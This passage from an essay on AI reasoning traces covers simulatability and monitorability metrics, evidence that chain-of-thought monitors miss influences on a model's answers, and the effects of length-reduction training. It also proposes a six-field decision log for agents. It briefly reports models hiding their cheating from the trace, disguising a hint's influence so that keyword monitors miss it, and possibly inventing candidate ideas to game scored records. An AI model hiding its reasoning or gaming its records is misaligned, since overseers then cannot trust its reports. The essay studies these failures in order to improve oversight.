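The first is simulatability gain. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask whether an explanation helps an observer to predict the model's answers to similar questions. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease, and the observer, another AI model, has to predict its decision about a second patient who differs only in age. The observer predicts once without the explanation and once with it. If its accuracy is $a_0$ without and $a_1$ with the explanation, the normalised gain is

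$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

An explanation that raises accuracy from 80 to 86 percent has a gain of 30 percent, because it removes 6 of the 20 points of error.

The gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions. Mayne and colleagues mainly tested explanations written for users, but reached the same conclusions with reasoning traces. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of the same answer from other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information an outsider doesn't have.

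But 5 to 15 percent of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

Monitorability scores measure whether a monitor can detect a chosen property from the trace. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes three kinds of test from OpenAI's set, which check whether the trace reveals an outside influence, the steps needed to solve the task, or a property of the final response. The test for influences has to allow for answers that would have been the same without the influence. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, do this with the same calculation as METR. Let $R$ be the smallest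 share of the hinted answers in which the hint must have mattered, and $d$ the share whose trace acknowledges it. The score is $d/R$, capped at 1. In METR's example $R$ is about 48 percent, so a model that acknowledged the hint in 24 percent of traces would score about 0.5, roughly twice its raw disclosure rate.

A monitor could get a perfect score on this measure by reporting an influence in every case. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) explains that OpenAI's composite score therefore also counts false alarms, both with and without the hint. The paper also points out that the usual definition of an influenced answer leaves out cases where a hint affects the reasoning but not the result, which a historian would also want to know about.

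Bürger and colleagues used their score to re-examine the idea that traces are informative when a model needs them. They chose questions that the model had less than a 1 percent chance of answering correctly without a trace. In a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24 percent, but these influences almost never appeared in the traces.

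This result need not contradict METR's, because the two experiments tested different things. METR's complex clues took several written steps to use. A model diagnosing a patient may need to write out steps to convert laboratory values, but may take the patient's sex into account without writing anything. Bürger and colleagues suggest that an influence will reliably appear in the trace only if the model has to spend many consecutive steps on it. That is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why both results are right.

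A trace can do well on one kind of score and badly on the other. If a model writes that it diagnosed diabetes because of high glucose, an observer could use this to predict its answers for many other patients, even if the trace omits a colleague's suggestion that settled the diagnosis. Another trace might disclose that the model followed the colleague but not show how it weighs glucose against age. Simulatability also depends on the model's consistency. If a model gives its most common answer to a question only 60 percent of the time, nobody can predict its answer correctly more than 60 percent of the time, however good the trace is.

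### Shorter traces

A complete record can be too long for anyone to read, and long traces are expensive to generate, so developers train models to write less. This training targets the length of the trace but doesn't directly target its content. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured its effect on faithfulness and monitorability scores in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*.

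Three small reasoning models were trained on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, using three methods to control the length of their attempts. One method cut off any attempt that reached a fixed length. Another put a target length in the prompt and penalised the model for going over or under it. The third rewarded correct answers for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

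Simulatability gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and setting, but not always because the traces were shorter:

| Model and method | Reduction in length | Gain before | Gain after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, target length | about 70% | 38.4% | about 21% |
| Qwen3-4B, shorter than other attempts | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, shorter than other attempts | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

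Most of the losses came from inconsistent answers. Before the training, Olmo3-7B diagnosed diabetes in every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and in almost nobody else, and it named glucose as the deciding factor in its traces. After training with a medium target length, it diagnosed diabetes in about half of prediabetic patients and a quarter of those with normal glucose. It still described glucose as the main risk factor in its traces, but it followed that rule less often, and the gain on this task fell from 76.7 to 11.8 percent.

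Monitorability held up better. In one test, the prompt revealed the user's preferences, and the monitor had to detect whether the model had adjusted its answer to suit them. Scores never fell by more than 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1, although some traces were 70 percent shorter. Even very short traces tended to begin with a summary of the user, such as a remark that Greg leans left. (That is good for monitoring, but it also shows why stored traces are a privacy problem.)

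The other test added a sentence to a medical question, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. Scores usually fell by 0.1 or less, but all three models lost more than 0.2 with the shortest target, 512 tokens. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the colleagues. Qwen3-4B more often kept mentioning them but presented them as agreeing with a clinical argument. It did this in 37 percent of the responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 11 percent. A monitor that only searched for the word "colleagues" would have missed this change.

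These losses were larger where training had compressed a model's traces further below their original length. The number of words alone doesn't explain them. With the 512-token target, Olmo3-7B wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did after training with a fixed cut-off, but scored 0.49 to Qwen3-8B's 0.83. A developer who wants readable records might therefore do better to keep the full trace and shorten a copy.

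### One decision in six fields

A shorter record could also be a different kind of document, written at each decision. Air Street Press proposes one for human scientists. Its essay starts from Medawar's complaint and argues that AI models need records of rejected ideas to learn scientific judgement. The essay is about training data and doesn't discuss whether reasoning traces are faithful, but the six fields it recommends would also suit an AI agent.

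Here is an invented example. An agent has to find out why a shop's sales report for March is lower than the bank's total.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence at 14:02 | The report is 3.1% too low. The shortfall starts on 12 March (log lines 40–52). |
| Candidates | A: an old exchange rate. B: the program deletes genuine sales as duplicates. C: a missing file, unlikely because all 31 seem to be there. |
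| Expected result, confidence and cost | A: only foreign sales are low; 60%; 2 minutes, $0.05. B: deleted sales have different receipt numbers; 30%; 10 minutes, $0.20. C: one day has no sales; 5%; 1 minute, $0.02. |
| Choice and reason | Test A first, because it is the most likely and takes only 2 minutes. |
| What happened, 14:05 | Foreign and domestic sales are equally low (log line 61). |
| Change of view | A falls to 5% and B rises to about 70%. Test B next. |

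If B turned out to be right, an ordinary summary would probably report that the agent had found a fault in how the program removes duplicates. It would omit the exchange rate and the fact that the agent had first thought it twice as likely as B. Holmes would have learned the expected result and the price from an entry like this for Krebs's first test of ornithine.

The agent has to complete the first four fields before it runs the test, and the software can enforce this by blocking the test until they are filled in. Readers can check the evidence and the outcome against the log, but they have only the agent's word for the candidates, the confidence and the reason. Over hundreds of entries, though, they can see whether the ideas it rates at 60 percent are right about 60 percent of the time. They can also raise the stated cost of a test and see whether the agent still chooses it.

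The log contains no results for options the agent never tried, so it can't show that the agent chose well. Air Street Press suggests that laboratories sometimes pay to run their second choice too. An agent checking a sales report can do this much faster than a biologist whose experiment takes weeks.

People who know that their records will be scored tend to write them up afterwards to look good. Air Street Press would rather have ten minutes of honest reflection on a decision than an hour of performance. Similarly, if developers reward entries with several well-argued candidates, a model may learn to settle on one and then invent the others, much as OpenAI's penalised models learned to keep their cheating out of the trace. Rewarding accurate confidence figures would be safer, because they can be checked against the outcome in the log, but training would still shape the text. Developers could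 instead score the entries only in tests and never in training. This would give them an honest measure of how good the records are, but they would need another way to improve them.
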